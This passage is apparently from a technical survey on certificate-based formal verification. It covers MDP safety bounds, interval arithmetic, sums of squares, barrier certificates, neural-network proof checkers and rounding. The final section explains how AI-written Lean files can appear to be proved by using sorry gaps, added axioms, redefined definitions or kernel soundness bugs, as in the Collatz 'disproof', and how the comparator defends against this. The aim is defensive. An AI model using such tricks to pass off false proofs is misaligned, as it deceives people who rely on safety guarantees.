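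Chatterjee and colleagues rule this out with a *ranking function*, which gives each state a number of steps or infinity. Bad states have rank 0. An action supports the claimed bound at state s if its average of x over the next states is at least x(s). If s is not bad, its rank must be at least one higher than the lowest rank among the states that such actions can lead to. Every state with a positive lower bound must have a finite rank. "Done" leads only to itself, so its rank must be at least one higher than itself, which is possible only if the rank is infinite. Its lower bound must therefore be 0.

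In the example, the values 0.024 for "ok" and 0.12 for "warn" pass the check, with ranks 2 for "ok", 1 for "warn" and 0 for "crash". The maximum probability from "ok" is therefore between 0.024 and 0.025.

The restriction on actions matters when a policy can wait forever. Suppose a state has one action that stays in that state and another that crashes with probability 0.1 and otherwise ends safely. A claimed lower bound of 1 passes the reverse check because of the waiting action. The claim fails the ranking condition because only the other action can lead to a crash, and that action supports a bound of only 0.1.

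Safety claims usually need an upper bound on the probability of harm, which is the easier case. Replacing the maximum in B with a minimum gives an upper bound for the best policy instead of the worst. In the example, ok = 0.005 and warn = 0.05 prove that some policy keeps the risk at or below one in 200. Chatterjee and colleagues also give certificates for expected costs, and *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) covers combinations of requirements on infinite runs.

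### Certificates from Storm

Chatterjee and colleagues proved in Isabelle that their certificates are sound and generated a Standard ML checker that uses exact fractions. The code that builds an MDP from a higher-level description and the code that reads the files are unverified, so they belong to the trusted base along with Isabelle's code generator and the ML compiler.

They also extended Storm, a widely used model checker for probabilistic systems, to produce certificates in two ways. *Policy iteration* alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Here it uses exact fractions, and its exact answer is itself a certificate. *Interval iteration* runs value iteration from both below and above until the two results are close. It uses floating-point numbers, and with ordinary rounding many of its certificates failed the exact check.

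One change that helped was rounding the lower values down and the upper values up, so that rounding errors can only loosen the bounds. Another was *smoothing*, which mixes each new value with some of the old one and makes small rounding errors less likely to break the inequality. The best variant used both, with 5 percent of the old value in each mix. While writing this code, the team also found bugs in Storm by checking certificates.

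Policy iteration, interval iteration or both produced valid certificates for 396 of 447 benchmark instances, with limits of 15 minutes and 16 GB of memory. With certificates, policy iteration typically took at most twice as long as without them, and interval iteration took about 1.5 to 4 times as long. Models with up to 100,000 states usually took less than a minute, while those with over 10 million usually ran out of time.

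The verified checker needed a few seconds for models with up to about 100,000 states, and usually less than 30 seconds for up to a million. It spent much of that time reading the files. Adding this check to exact policy iteration roughly doubled the total time, and some further instances exceeded the limits.

### Verifying the solver instead

The alternative is to prove the solver correct. *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes* (Schäffeler and Abdulaziz, 2022) does this in Isabelle for four algorithms, in about 13,000 lines. The solvers maximise *discounted* rewards, where each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by a fixed factor below one. Discounting gives the Bellman update a single fixed point, so the difficulty with lower bounds does not arise. The probability of ever crashing is not discounted, so these solvers do not compute it directly.

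Exact arithmetic was the main obstacle, because the fractions grow with every iteration. On 47 planning problems, verified value iteration solved 24 with exact fractions and 41 with floating-point numbers, but the floating-point results had no guarantee. Running an unverified solver first, and then one verified exact iteration that in effect checks a certificate, solved 40 with a guarantee.

*Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration* (Schäffeler and Abdulaziz, 2024) uses models that describe states with variables instead of listing every state. The algorithm approximates the value of each state and computes a bound on the error. An unverified solver solves the linear programs this requires, and a verified checker certifies the solutions. The algorithm took 92 seconds on a model of a ring of 19 computers, each working or broken, which has about half a million states. On larger rings,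 the solver could not find an exact solution.

To avoid slow arithmetic on fractions, Kohlen and colleagues verified a version of interval iteration that uses floating-point numbers. They proved that the true probability always lies between the lower value, rounded down, and the upper value, rounded up. The proof extends to code in LLVM, a low-level language used by compilers. On 49 benchmarks with 1 million to 100 million states, their solver was about as fast as unverified versions and never reached the 10-minute limit. These times exclude the earlier steps of building and simplifying the model, and the code for those steps is unverified.

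The verified solver therefore currently handles larger models than certificates do, although its tests ran on a machine with much more memory. But any change to the solver requires a new proof, whereas a certificate checker can stay unchanged when solvers improve. Certificates also suit proof by reflection better, because a proof assistant can run the check itself and obtain a theorem about the model.

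### When the probabilities are estimates

All these theorems take the transition probabilities as given. If engineers estimate that continuing crashes with probability 0.1, the theorem is about a model in which that probability is exactly 0.1. A common remedy is to replace each probability with an interval and compute B with the worst choice of values from those intervals that sums to 1. The modified B is also monotone, so the Knaster–Tarski argument still works, although an interval checker needs its own soundness proof.

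The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes how to compute intervals for unknown transition probabilities from data, for example with Hoeffding's inequality. If n independent trials each have the same probability p of some outcome, the observed frequency differs from p by t or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2nt²). *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) divides the permitted failure probability δ equally among the unknown transitions, so that all the intervals hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ.

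The crash example has four unknown probabilities, one per action. Suppose the observed frequencies happen to equal the values in the model, and δ is 5 percent. The bounds from "ok" are then:

| Observations of each action | Interval | Largest crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±0.050 | 0.048 |
| 10,000 | ±0.016 | 0.031 |
| Probabilities known exactly | ±0 | 0.024 |

Intervals designed for yes-or-no outcomes can be tighter than Hoeffding's. With 1,000 observations, including 50 crashes, Hoeffding's interval for the probability of a crash after stopping still includes 0. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) suggests Clopper–Pearson intervals, which exclude 0 once the outcome has occurred. An interval that includes 0 is a particular problem for lower bounds, because a ranking function depends on which steps are possible. For upper bounds, the greater danger is a missing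 transition. If nobody has seen "ok" lead straight to "crash" and the designer leaves that step out, the theorem treats it as impossible.

With intervals, the theorem has an extra hypothesis, which is that every true probability lies in its interval. If this holds, the probability of a crash from "ok" is at most 0.031. The checker proves this implication, but the hypothesis rests on statistics. The 95 percent confidence means the method of collecting data produces correct intervals at least 95 percent of the time, not that these particular intervals are correct with that probability.

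For rare harms, the chance that the confidence intervals miss the true probabilities can outweigh the risk in the theorem. Suppose a designer collects 10,000 observations of each action, computes 95 percent confidence intervals, and uses the system only if the resulting bound on the probability of a crash is at most 0.031. The probability that the designer uses the system and it crashes in one run could be as high as 0.05 + 0.031 = 0.081. Raising the confidence to 99.9 percent widens the intervals only to ±0.021. The bound rises to 0.033, but the total falls to about 0.034 because the intervals now have only a 0.001 chance of missing.

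A proof assistant could also check the proof of Hoeffding's inequality and the division of δ. The theorem would then assume only that the observations are independent and that the probabilities are the same in testing and in use. More data from the same source cannot guarantee the second assumption. For example, a vehicle tested only on dry roads may crash more often in the rain.

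## Continuous dynamics and neural networks

Water levels, vehicle positions and the inputs of a neural network are real numbers, so a faithful model of them has infinitely many states. A checker for such a model has to cover whole ranges of states at once. It also has to avoid computing with exact real numbers, because no program can reliably compare them.

### Why programs cannot compare exact real numbers

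A program can represent a real number by a procedure that returns a fraction as close to the number as the user asks. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *Delta-Decidability over the Reals*, use this idea to turn the halting problem into a question about equality. For a program M, define

a = h(1)/2 + h(2)/4 + h(3)/8 + …

where h(t) is 1 if M halts at step t and 0 otherwise. Running M for k steps gives a to within 2⁻ᵏ, so a program can approximate a as closely as it likes. But a = 0 exactly when M never halts, so no algorithm can decide for every M whether a equals 0. Since a is never negative, no algorithm can decide whether a ≤ 0 either.

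If a real number is positive, a close enough approximation proves it. *Certified Exact Transcendental Real Number Computation in Coq* (2008) presents a tactic that searches for a positive fraction below a given real number. The search succeeds if the number is positive, stops with an error if it is negative, and runs forever if it is zero.

Checkers therefore compute with whole numbers or fractions, or with floating-point numbers whose rounding errors they can bound. Real numbers appear only in the specification and the soundness theorem, which the kernel never has to evaluate.

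### Interval arithmetic

Consider a system whose next state is x′ = 0.9x + w, where w is an unknown disturbance between −0.05 and 0.05. The claim is that if |x| ≤ 1, then |x′| ≤ 1. Interval arithmetic replaces each variable with its range:

0.9 × [−1, 1] + [−0.05, 0.05] = [−0.95, 0.95]

The result lies inside [−1, 1], so [−1, 1] is an inductive invariant. This calculation covers infinitely many states and disturbances. By the soundness theorem, which is proved by induction on the expression, if every variable lies in its interval, the value of the expression lies in the computed interval. The theorem still holds if the checker rounds lower endpoints down and upper endpoints up, so it can keep its numbers short.

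Interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of a variable as independent. If x lies in [0, 1], it gives [−1, 1] for x − x. For 2x² − 2x + 1 it gives [−1, 3], although the true minimum is 1/2. The usual remedy is to split the range. With four equal pieces, interval arithmetic proves that the polynomial is never negative on [0, 1].

Splitting is too slow when an expression subtracts two nearly equal quantities, as when bounding the error of an approximation. On [0, 0.1], sin x and x differ by less than 0.0002, but proving this with plain intervals takes about 3,000 equal pieces. With a Taylor expansion, one piece is enough. The checker replaces sin x with x − x³/6 plus an error of at most 0.0000001, so the two copies of x cancel before it computes any interval.

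Rocq's `interval` tactic computes Taylor expansions as needed and does all its calculations inside the logic by reflection, according to *Proving Tight Bounds on Univariate Expressions in Coq*. Its floating-point numbers were originally data defined in Coq, which are slow to compute with. *Primitive Floats in Coq* (Bertholon, Martin-Dorel and Roux, 2019) made the processor's floating-point arithmetic available for such proofs.

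### Sums of squares

No finite number of bounded pieces can prove that 2x² − 2x + 1 is non-negative for every real x. An identity proves it at once:

2x² − 2x + 1 = x² + (x − 1)²

The certificate consists of the polynomials x and x − 1. The checker expands the right side and compares coefficients, and the soundness theorem relies only on the fact that squares are never negative. The method also works on restricted ranges. For example, x + 1 = ½(x + 1)² + ½(1 − x²) proves that x + 1 ≥ 0 wherever x² ≤ 1.

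Every non-negative polynomial in one variable is a sum of squares, but some non-negative polynomials in several variables are not, so the sum-of-squares method is incomplete. The standard counterexample is x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1.

Numerical solvers can find the squares quickly, but their answers are approximate. Suppose the target is 2x² − 2x + 1 and a solver returns squares that add up to 1.999x² − 2x + 1.001, which is a different polynomial. This sum corresponds to a symmetric matrix of coefficients, and a polynomial is a sum of squares if such a matrix has no negative eigenvalue. Here the smallest eigenvalue is about 0.38. Correcting two entries by 0.001 cannot make it negative, so the target polynomial is a sum of squares too.

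*A reflexive tactic for polynomial positivity using numerical solvers and floating-point computations* (Martin-Dorel and Roux, 2017) automates this kind of argument in Coq. Their *ValidSDP* (2023) describes checking a solver's answer with exact fractions as simple but computationally intensive. Their tactic instead uses floating-point computations, with proved bounds on the rounding errors.

Roux (2022), in *A Reflexive Tactic for Polynomial Positivity using Numerical Solvers and Floating-Point Computations*, warns that solvers can be wrong without notice, and gives an example. A loop starts with x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1.5² and repeats two assignments, x₁ := x₁x₂ and then x₂ := −x₁. An optimiser proposed this invariant:

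1 + 2.46x₁² + 2.46x₂² − 2.46x₁²x₂² − 0.0000005(x₁⁴ + x₂⁴) ≥ 0

A run that starts at x₁ = x₂ = 1.06 violates this invariant after three rounds, when the left side is about −2.4, so no sound checker could accept a certificate for it.

*Formal Proofs for Nonlinear Optimization* (2014) instead keeps the solver's error in the certificate as a small leftover polynomial, alongside squares with exact fractional coefficients. A reflexive checker in Coq confirms that the squares and the leftover add up correctly, and computes a lower bound on the leftover. In the example above, the leftover is 0.001x² − 0.001, which is at least −0.001. This proves only that 2x² − 2x + 1 ≥ −0.001, which is enough if the claim has some slack.

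Both approaches have trouble when a polynomial touches zero. For (x − 1)², the smallest eigenvalue is 0, and changing the coefficient of x² from 1 to 0.999 makes the value at x = 1 negative. *On the Generation of Positivstellensatz Witnesses in Degenerate Cases* (2011) describes a method that searches for exact witnesses in such cases and converts them to Coq proofs, though the search can still fail because of floating-point errors.

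### Verified quantifier elimination

Tarski's method decides every sentence built from polynomial inequalities, including those that sums of squares miss. It removes one variable at a time. For example, "there is an x with x² + bx + c = 0" becomes b² − 4c ≥ 0. The result can contain design parameters. Suppose the system above is x′ = ax + w, and a designer wants to know which values of a keep |x| ≤ 1. Eliminating x and w gives the exact answer, |a| ≤ 0.95.

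Cohen and Mahboubi (2012), in *Formal proofs in real algebraic geometry*, verified a quantifier elimination procedure in Coq with SSReflect. They represent formulas as data, define their meaning with `holds`, and compute the Boolean value of quantifier-free formulas with `qf_eval`. The main theorem is that, for any values of the free variables, the original formula holds exactly when `qf_eval` returns true on the quantifier-free formula that the procedure produces.

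Much of the programming difficulty comes from coefficients whose values are unknown. To eliminate x from a formula about ax² + bx + c, the procedure needs the leading coefficient, which is a unless a is 0. It cannot test whether a is 0 while a is a variable, so it has to produce a formula that covers both cases. These cases multiply as the procedure removes more variables.

The theorem requires a number system with decidable comparisons, so that an algorithm can determine, for example, whether any two numbers are equal. The *real algebraic numbers*, which are the real roots of nonzero polynomials with rational coefficients, meet this requirement, and Cohen formalised them separately.

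The procedure is complete but unusable as a checker, because its running time can grow as a tower of exponentials in the number of quantifiers and its basic operations use slow data structures and locked definitions. Cohen and Mahboubi call it "totally ineffective for the time being" and report no timings. They planned to verify a faster algorithm rather than optimise this one. *A First Complete Algorithm for Real Quantifier Elimination in Isabelle/HOL* (2022) later presented a verified complete procedure in Isabelle. For most safety checks, intervals and sums of squares remain more practical, although they are incomplete.

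### Differential equations

Many physical models specify how fast a quantity changes, not its value at the next step. Sometimes a formula gives the exact solution, and *Certifying Differential Equation Solutions from Computer Algebra Systems in Isabelle/HOL* (2021) uses an untrusted algebra program to find it and Isabelle to check it. This is the usual certificate pattern, since checking a proposed solution by differentiating it is much easier than finding one.

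Most equations have no such formula, so a solver has to enclose the solutions in sets. Take dx/dt = −x with x between 0.9 and 1 at the start, and a time step of 0.1:

1. Guess that x stays in [0.8, 1] during the whole step. The rate of change is then between −1 and −0.8, so x falls by at most 0.1. Since it never leaves [0.8, 1], the guess is right.
2. By Taylor's theorem, x at the end of the step is 0.9 times its starting value, plus 0.005 times some number in [0.8, 1].
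3. Interval arithmetic gives [0.814, 0.905]. The exact range is about [0.8144, 0.9048].

The enclosure becomes the starting set for the next step. In two or more dimensions, boxes can grow quickly even if the true set does not. If each step turns a square by 45 degrees and the solver draws a new upright box around the result, the box's sides are 16 times as long after one full turn.

Immler's solver, verified in Isabelle, reduces this growth with *affine arithmetic*, which records how the errors in different variables depend on each other. Its main application is the Lorenz attractor, a set that solutions of three simple equations approach while moving chaotically. Warwick Tucker's proof that the attractor exists and is chaotic relied on C++ programs. Immler (2015) notes that these programs were unverified and that Tucker had found and fixed bugs in them.

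Tucker's argument follows solutions from one crossing of a plane to the next. A program therefore has to enclose both the next crossing point and the effect of a small change in the starting point. Immler first computed a verified enclosure of the attractor and then, in *A Verified ODE Solver and the Lorenz Attractor* (2018), used the solver to certify Tucker's computations. This is a demanding test because small errors in the starting set grow rapidly in a chaotic system.

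### Barrier certificates

Following solutions step by step covers only a limited time. A *barrier certificate* extends the inductive invariant to continuous time. It is a smooth function B that meets three conditions:

- B ≤ 0 at every initial state;
- B > 0 at every bad state;
- B never increases along a solution.

For example, let dx/dt = y − x and dy/dt = −x − y. The system starts with x² + y² ≤ 1, and states with x ≥ 2 are bad. Take B = x² + y² − 1. It is at most 0 at the start and at least 3 at every bad state. Its rate of change is

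2x(y − x) + 2y(−x − y) = −2x² − 2y²

which is never positive, so no solution ever reaches a bad state. The checker only differentiates polynomials and tests inequalities, for which it can use sums of squares. It never solves the equations.

A checker that tests the third condition only on the boundary, where B = 0, is unsound. If dx/dt = 1 and B = x³, the rate of change of B is 3x², which is 0 at the boundary, yet a solution that starts at x = −1 crosses the boundary and reaches x = 1. Requiring B to decrease strictly at the boundary rules this out. An attempt to prove the faulty checker sound would expose the mistake.

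If a quantity stays constant, the proof is even simpler. *Scalable Automated Verification for Cyber-Physical Systems in Isabelle/HOL* (2024) includes a model of rotation in which the velocity components d₁ and d₂ change at the rates −wd₂ and wd₁. The rate of change of d₁² + d₂² is then −2wd₁d₂ + 2wd₁d₂ = 0, so the speed is constant. Isabelle proves the full invariant in one line, although the solution involves sines and cosines.

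### Safety up to a margin δ

Sine and the exponential function fall outside Tarski's method, and exact decisions about them may be impossible. Gao and colleagues show that they become possible if the answer may be wrong by a small margin. For a claim with bounded quantifiers and a positive fraction δ, their algorithm always returns one of two answers:

- "true", which means that the claim is true;
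- "δ-false", which means that a slightly stricter version of the claim is false.

The algorithm turns the claim into a single number, its margin. An inequality t ≥ 0 has margin t. "And" becomes a minimum and "or" a maximum, while "for all" and "there exists" become a minimum and a maximum over the variable's range. The algorithm computes the margin to within δ/4 and compares the result with δ/2, so it never has to compare real numbers exactly. If the result is at least δ/2, the true margin is positive. Otherwise the true margin is less than δ.

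In a safety check, the answers mean "safe" and "δ-unsafe". For x′ = 0.9x + w, the margin of |x′| ≤ 1 is 0.05. With δ = 0.01, the algorithm must return "safe". With δ = 0.1, it may return "δ-unsafe" even though the system is safe, because the stricter claim |x′| ≤ 0.9 is false. "δ-unsafe" means only that some disturbance of size δ could make the system unsafe, so the designer should try a smaller δ or look for an actual failure.

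A smaller δ does not always help. If w can be as large as 0.1, then |x′| ≤ 1 still holds, but with margin 0, so the algorithm returns "δ-unsafe" for every δ. A designer may welcome this warning, since the slightest error in the model could make the safety claim false.

The relaxed problem is also easier than Tarski's. It is NP-complete for claims that some point in a bounded region meets conditions involving sine and the exponential function. It is PSPACE-complete for claims involving well-behaved differential equations, even those with many quantifiers. Gao and colleagues prove that, for arbitrary computable functions, the problem becomes undecidable again if either the bounds or the margin is removed.

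The solver dReal searches for a failure and reports either that none exists or that one exists up to a numerical perturbation δ. According to *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014), dReal also produces logical proofs of its answers, which a proof assistant can check.

### Bounding a small network

Many neural networks consist of weighted sums and the function ReLU(z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Here is a very small one:

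y = ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(x)

The claim is that y ≤ 0.3 for every x in [0, 1]. It is true, because y = −x up to x = ½ and y = x − 1 after that, so y is never positive. Interval arithmetic proves the claim only after splitting the range finely enough:

| Equal pieces | Upper bound on y | Proves y ≤ 0.3? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No |
| 2 | 0.5 | No |
| 4 | 0.25 | Yes |

A Lean checker can do this with whole numbers, by measuring in units of 1/n when there are n pieces:

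```
def relu (z : Int) : Int := max z 0

-- upper bound on y for x from i/n to (i+1)/n, in units of 1/n
def netTop (n i : Int) : Int := relu (2 * (i + 1) - n) - relu i

def netCheck (n : Nat) : Bool :=
  (List.range n).all fun i => decide (10 * netTop n i ≤ 3 * n)

theorem netCheck_sound {n : Nat} (hn : 0 < n)
    (h : netCheck n = true) (x : ℝ) (h0 : 0 ≤ x) (h1 : x ≤ 1) :
    max (2 * x - 1) 0 - max x 0 ≤ 3 / 10
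```

`netCheck 2` returns false and `netCheck 4` returns true. The theorem is about real numbers, but the kernel only has to compute with integers. The hypothesis `0 < n` is necessary because `netCheck 0` has no pieces to test and returns true.

The stronger claim y ≤ 0 is also true, but no amount of splitting can prove it, because the upper bound on the last piece equals the width of that piece, which is always positive. Splitting also becomes impractical with many inputs, since halving each of 64 ranges gives 2⁶⁴ pieces.

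Linear bounds do better because they preserve the dependence on x. Over the whole range, 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, and a straight line through the two ends of the ReLU curve gives ReLU(2x − 1) ≤ x. Since ReLU(x) = x on this range, y ≤ x − x = 0 without splitting. CROWN, a widely used method for bounding the outputs of networks, passes such linear bounds from layer to layer.

### Checkers for proofs about networks

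Another approach splits on the behaviour of each ReLU instead of splitting the input range. In the example, either 2x − 1 ≤ 0 and y = −x, or 2x − 1 ≥ 0 and y = x − 1. Both cases are linear, so a Farkas certificate can refute y > 0.3 in each. The network verifier Marabou produces such proofs as trees with ReLU splits at the branches and Farkas certificates at the leaves, along with lemmas that tighten the bounds on individual neurons.

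Marabou's original proof checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point numbers. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) presents a replacement, Imarabou, written in the theorem prover Imandra. Imarabou computes with exact numbers, as did its first version, described in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023). Desmartin and colleagues proved that an accepted Farkas certificate rules out every solution, that each ReLU split covers all cases, and that Marabou's eight rules for tightening bounds are correct.

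Desmartin and colleagues tested Imarabou on 90 proofs about a network that steers a small wheeled robot without a map. Both checkers accepted every proof, but Imarabou took about 106 seconds on average and the C++ checker about 0.05. They attribute the difference in speed to exact arithmetic and to data structures chosen for ease of proof. They had not yet combined their lemmas into the soundness theorem that proof by reflection needs, which would show that an accepted tree proves the whole claim.

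*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) presents a Lean library in which users can define, train and verify neural networks. The library's programs and verifiers all represent a network as the same graph of operations, which has a precise meaning in Lean. External tools can supply bounds as certificates, and the intended theorem is that a property holds of the graph whenever the certificate checker returns true.

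One test uses a classifier for handwritten digits with 64 inputs, 10 outputs and no hidden layer. It was right on 349 of 360 images. For 318 of them, the checker certified that changing every input by up to 0.02 could not change the answer. It took an average of 0.032 milliseconds per image.

Of 30 queries about larger, multi-layer digit networks, Lean proved none with interval bounds and 6 with CROWN bounds in 14 to 23 seconds. An external solver found bounds for 13, but George and colleagues count such results only once Lean has replayed them. The 6 results are still weaker than kernel-checked theorems because these runs used Lean's built-in floating-point numbers, which the kernel cannot compute with.

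Other Lean work proves general facts about a kind of network instead of checking individual trained networks. For example, a 2025 project formalised Hopfield networks, a simple model of memory. All the networks in these checks are tiny compared with large language models, which have billions of weights.

### From real numbers to floating-point code

The theorem `netCheck_sound` is about a network that computes with real numbers, but a deployed network rounds after almost every operation. Rounding can make the result depend on the order of operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216, so then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0, but subtracting first gives 1. Graphics processors may add numbers in an order that changes from run to run, so the same program can give different results on the same input.

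Attackers can exploit rounding errors. George and colleagues cite Jia and Rinard, who in 2020 used such errors to refute robustness claims about verified networks. They also cite Szász and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that a verifier can be sound for real numbers but unsound for the deployed network.

A proof can represent the weights exactly, because every finite floating-point number is a fraction. It must also account for rounding during computation, most simply by treating it as a disturbance. If a computer evaluates 0.9x + w with an error of at most one millionth, then |x′| is at most 0.950001, and the invariant still holds. The claim's margin of 0.05 absorbs the error, and a claim with no margin would fail. For a large network, someone must also prove the error bound, which grows with the number of operations.

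A more exact method is to model the rounding itself. TorchLean defines 32-bit arithmetic bit by bit in Lean, including infinities and the special values for invalid results. George and colleagues proved that its basic operations return the exact result, rounded, as long as nothing overflows. One stage of training a small neural controller took 1,212 seconds with this model, compared with 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python.

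Another approach is to verify the deployed program directly, as *Wave Equation Numerical Resolution* (2011) does in Coq for a C program that simulates a vibrating string. The proof covers both the *method error*, which comes from replacing continuous time and space with a grid, and the rounding error. But it took a detailed analysis of one short program, and a network that runs on a graphics processor depends on large, unverified libraries. TorchLean can call such libraries for speed, but their agreement with the Lean model is an unproved assumption, though users can test it.

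## Judging what an accepted check has shown

Suppose a water company receives a Lean file, written entirely by an AI system, that ends with the theorem `tank_safe`. The company can use Lean to check whether the theorem has a valid proof, but it has to find out some other way whether a valid proof would mean that the real tank is safe.

Such files are becoming common. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 percent of them with Lean code, according to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The post treats Lean code as an important signal, but advises readers to run some tests first if an AI wrote it. Nobody had yet run those tests systematically on OpenAI's release.

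### Four levels of checking

The Lean Language Reference describes four checks of increasing strictness. The check a reader needs depends on the proof's author. An honest author wants a valid proof but may make mistakes, while a malicious one deliberately tries to mislead. Unreviewed AI output belongs in the malicious category.

The weakest check is the pair of blue check marks that the editor shows beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. They rule out tactic errors and gaps in that theorem's own proof, including `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof. A successful build gives the same assurance. However, the marks also appear when the proof relies on an earlier lemma whose proof is only `sorry`.

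The command `#print axioms tank_safe` reveals such gaps because it also lists the axioms behind the lemmas that the theorem uses. Lean's three standard axioms are `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. If the list includes `sorryAx`, some part of the proof is missing. A name containing `_native` indicates native evaluation. Any other name belongs to an axiom that somebody added, so trusting the theorem requires trusting that axiom.

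The next check is to run `lean4checker` with the option `--fresh`, which reads the files where Lean stores finished proofs and puts every declaration through the kernel again. This exposes errors in Lean's bookkeeping and theorems that a program added to Lean's records without having the kernel check them. But the tool assumes the files are correctly formatted, and an attacker could corrupt them. Building a Lean project also runs its author's code, and hostile code could take over the computer before any check begins.

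The strictest check, the *comparator*, deals with both dangers. The reader, or someone the reader trusts, first writes a *challenge* file with the definitions and the statement but no proof. For the tank, it would contain `newLevel`, `tankNext`, `Run` and `isBad`, followed by:

```
theorem tank_safe :
    ∀ s, Run tankNext [(6, false)] s → isBad s = false := by
  sorry
```

Whoever writes the proof submits a separate solution file. The comparator builds it in a sandbox, exports the proof as plain data and checks the data outside the sandbox. It accepts the solution only if the statement and all the definitions it depends on match the challenge exactly, every kernel in use accepts the proof, and the proof uses only permitted axioms. With `--paranoid`, the comparator uses several independently written kernels. The invariant and the checker `invCheck` can stay in the solution file, since nobody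 has to trust them.

In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny tried lower levels of checking on seven tiny files, six of which contain a trick. All seven build, although five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5 and one appears to prove that 1 is prime. The axiom list exposes two of the tricks, and replaying the proofs exposes a third, which skipped the kernel. The other three pass every automated check, including a separate kernel, because they change what a definition or a type means. Lean then proves a true statement, but not the one the reader has in mind. The reader can catch these tricks only by reading the definitions, unless the reader wrote those definitions in a challenge file.

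### Bugs in the kernels

Even the comparator relies on its kernels, and AI systems have become good at finding mistakes in them. A *soundness bug* is a mistake that lets a proof assistant accept a false statement. In early 2026, Anthropic's model Claude helped find seven soundness bugs in Rocq.

In July, Patrick Hulin found a bug in Lean's kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), only hostile code running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, so it did not affect the comparator.

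A more serious case followed within days. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which states that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean's official kernel and a week-old version of the independent kernel nanoda both accepted the "disproof".

The disproof is invalid. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that it exploited a different bug in each program. The official kernel lacked a check on certain data types, while the old version of nanoda had that check but lacked another. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reported the official kernel's bug with a short proof of `False`, the proposition that has no proof, and Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later. The current version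 of nanoda was already safe because its developer had fixed the other bug the week before. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that the official kernel's bug, unlike Hulin's, also affected the comparator.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched the official kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity and found further mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. The Lean 4.34.0 release in September fixed three soundness bugs that AI testing had uncovered. But according to Lean's release notes, nanoda also accepted a false proof based on another bug in the official kernel.

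In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who developed Isabelle, took the Collatz case as evidence against independent checkers. He knew of no soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had accepted and an independent checker had then caught. He also argued that storing whole proofs for such checks is a burden, and that the independent checker can fail too. Isabelle follows the design that Harrison defended for HOL, which does not need stored proofs.

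Selsam's results, which de Moura reported two days later, answer Paulson's main point well, since nanoda caught errors that the official kernel had missed. They do not show that two kernels are always enough, because someone who searches for bugs in both can combine those bugs in a single proof, as the Collatz file did.

A proof written in good faith is unlikely to trigger these bugs. The ones de Moura describes require special code that passes definitions directly to the kernel, and an ordinary proof by `decide` contains no such code. Breitner (2026) also reports in *Riemann con leche* never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to. That is reassuring, but it is weak evidence about future systems, and running the comparator takes little effort compared with the harm an unsafe tank could do.

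### More kernels, some with proofs

Lean's developers responded by testing more kernels and proving some of them correct. The Lean Kernel Arena compares kernels on 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones and some borderline cases that have no required answer. Breitner (2026) counted five kernels there in February, and by December there were 36. In a round late that year, nine of the 36 accepted at least one invalid proof, while the official kernel and nanoda rejected all 97.

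Speed matters for proofs by reflection, because each kernel has to run the checker itself. On one small Arena test, nanoda took 31 times as long as the official kernel, although it checks all of Mathlib in about half the time. A proof that passes quickly in one kernel may therefore time out in another.

Mario Carneiro wrote the kernel lean4lean in Lean so that he could prove theorems about it. *Lean4Lean* presents correctness proofs for parts of the kernel and reports that this work exposed a soundness bug. Because lean4lean closely follows the official kernel's design, the two are likely to share some bugs, as the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns. They did share the bug behind the Collatz proof. That bug occurred in inductive types, such as `even` and `Run`, which Carneiro's consistency proof did not yet cover. By December there were rumours that an AI had completed the theory,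 but nobody had published it.

Claude wrote con-leche, another kernel in Lean, together with its proof, under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. When a proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians used con-leche to check it. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) gives con-leche's main theorem, which is that every environment it accepts has a model in set theory. An environment is a collection of definitions and theorems. In the model, each type, including each proposition, corresponds to a set, and a proof of a proposition corresponds to a member of that proposition's set. `False` corresponds to the empty set, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of `False`.

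This is a strong result, but it has limits:

- The proof assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent.
- The theorem is about con-leche's code in Lean. The program that actually runs also depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, including the library for large integers.
- Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so a bug there could in principle have hidden an error. The Arena uses con-leche's own development as a test, and nanoda accepts it too.
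- The theorem does not imply that con-leche accepts every valid proof. In the Arena it gave no wrong answers, but declined to judge six valid proofs and three invalid ones.

To guard against compiler bugs, Breitner had an AI translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron. Breitner then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that con-ron faithfully implements con-leche's algorithm. Running both kernels helps because Lean's compiler and Rust's are unlikely to contain the same bug. But con-ron relies on the same consistency theorem as con-leche, so it offers no extra protection if that theorem doesn't mean what readers think it means.

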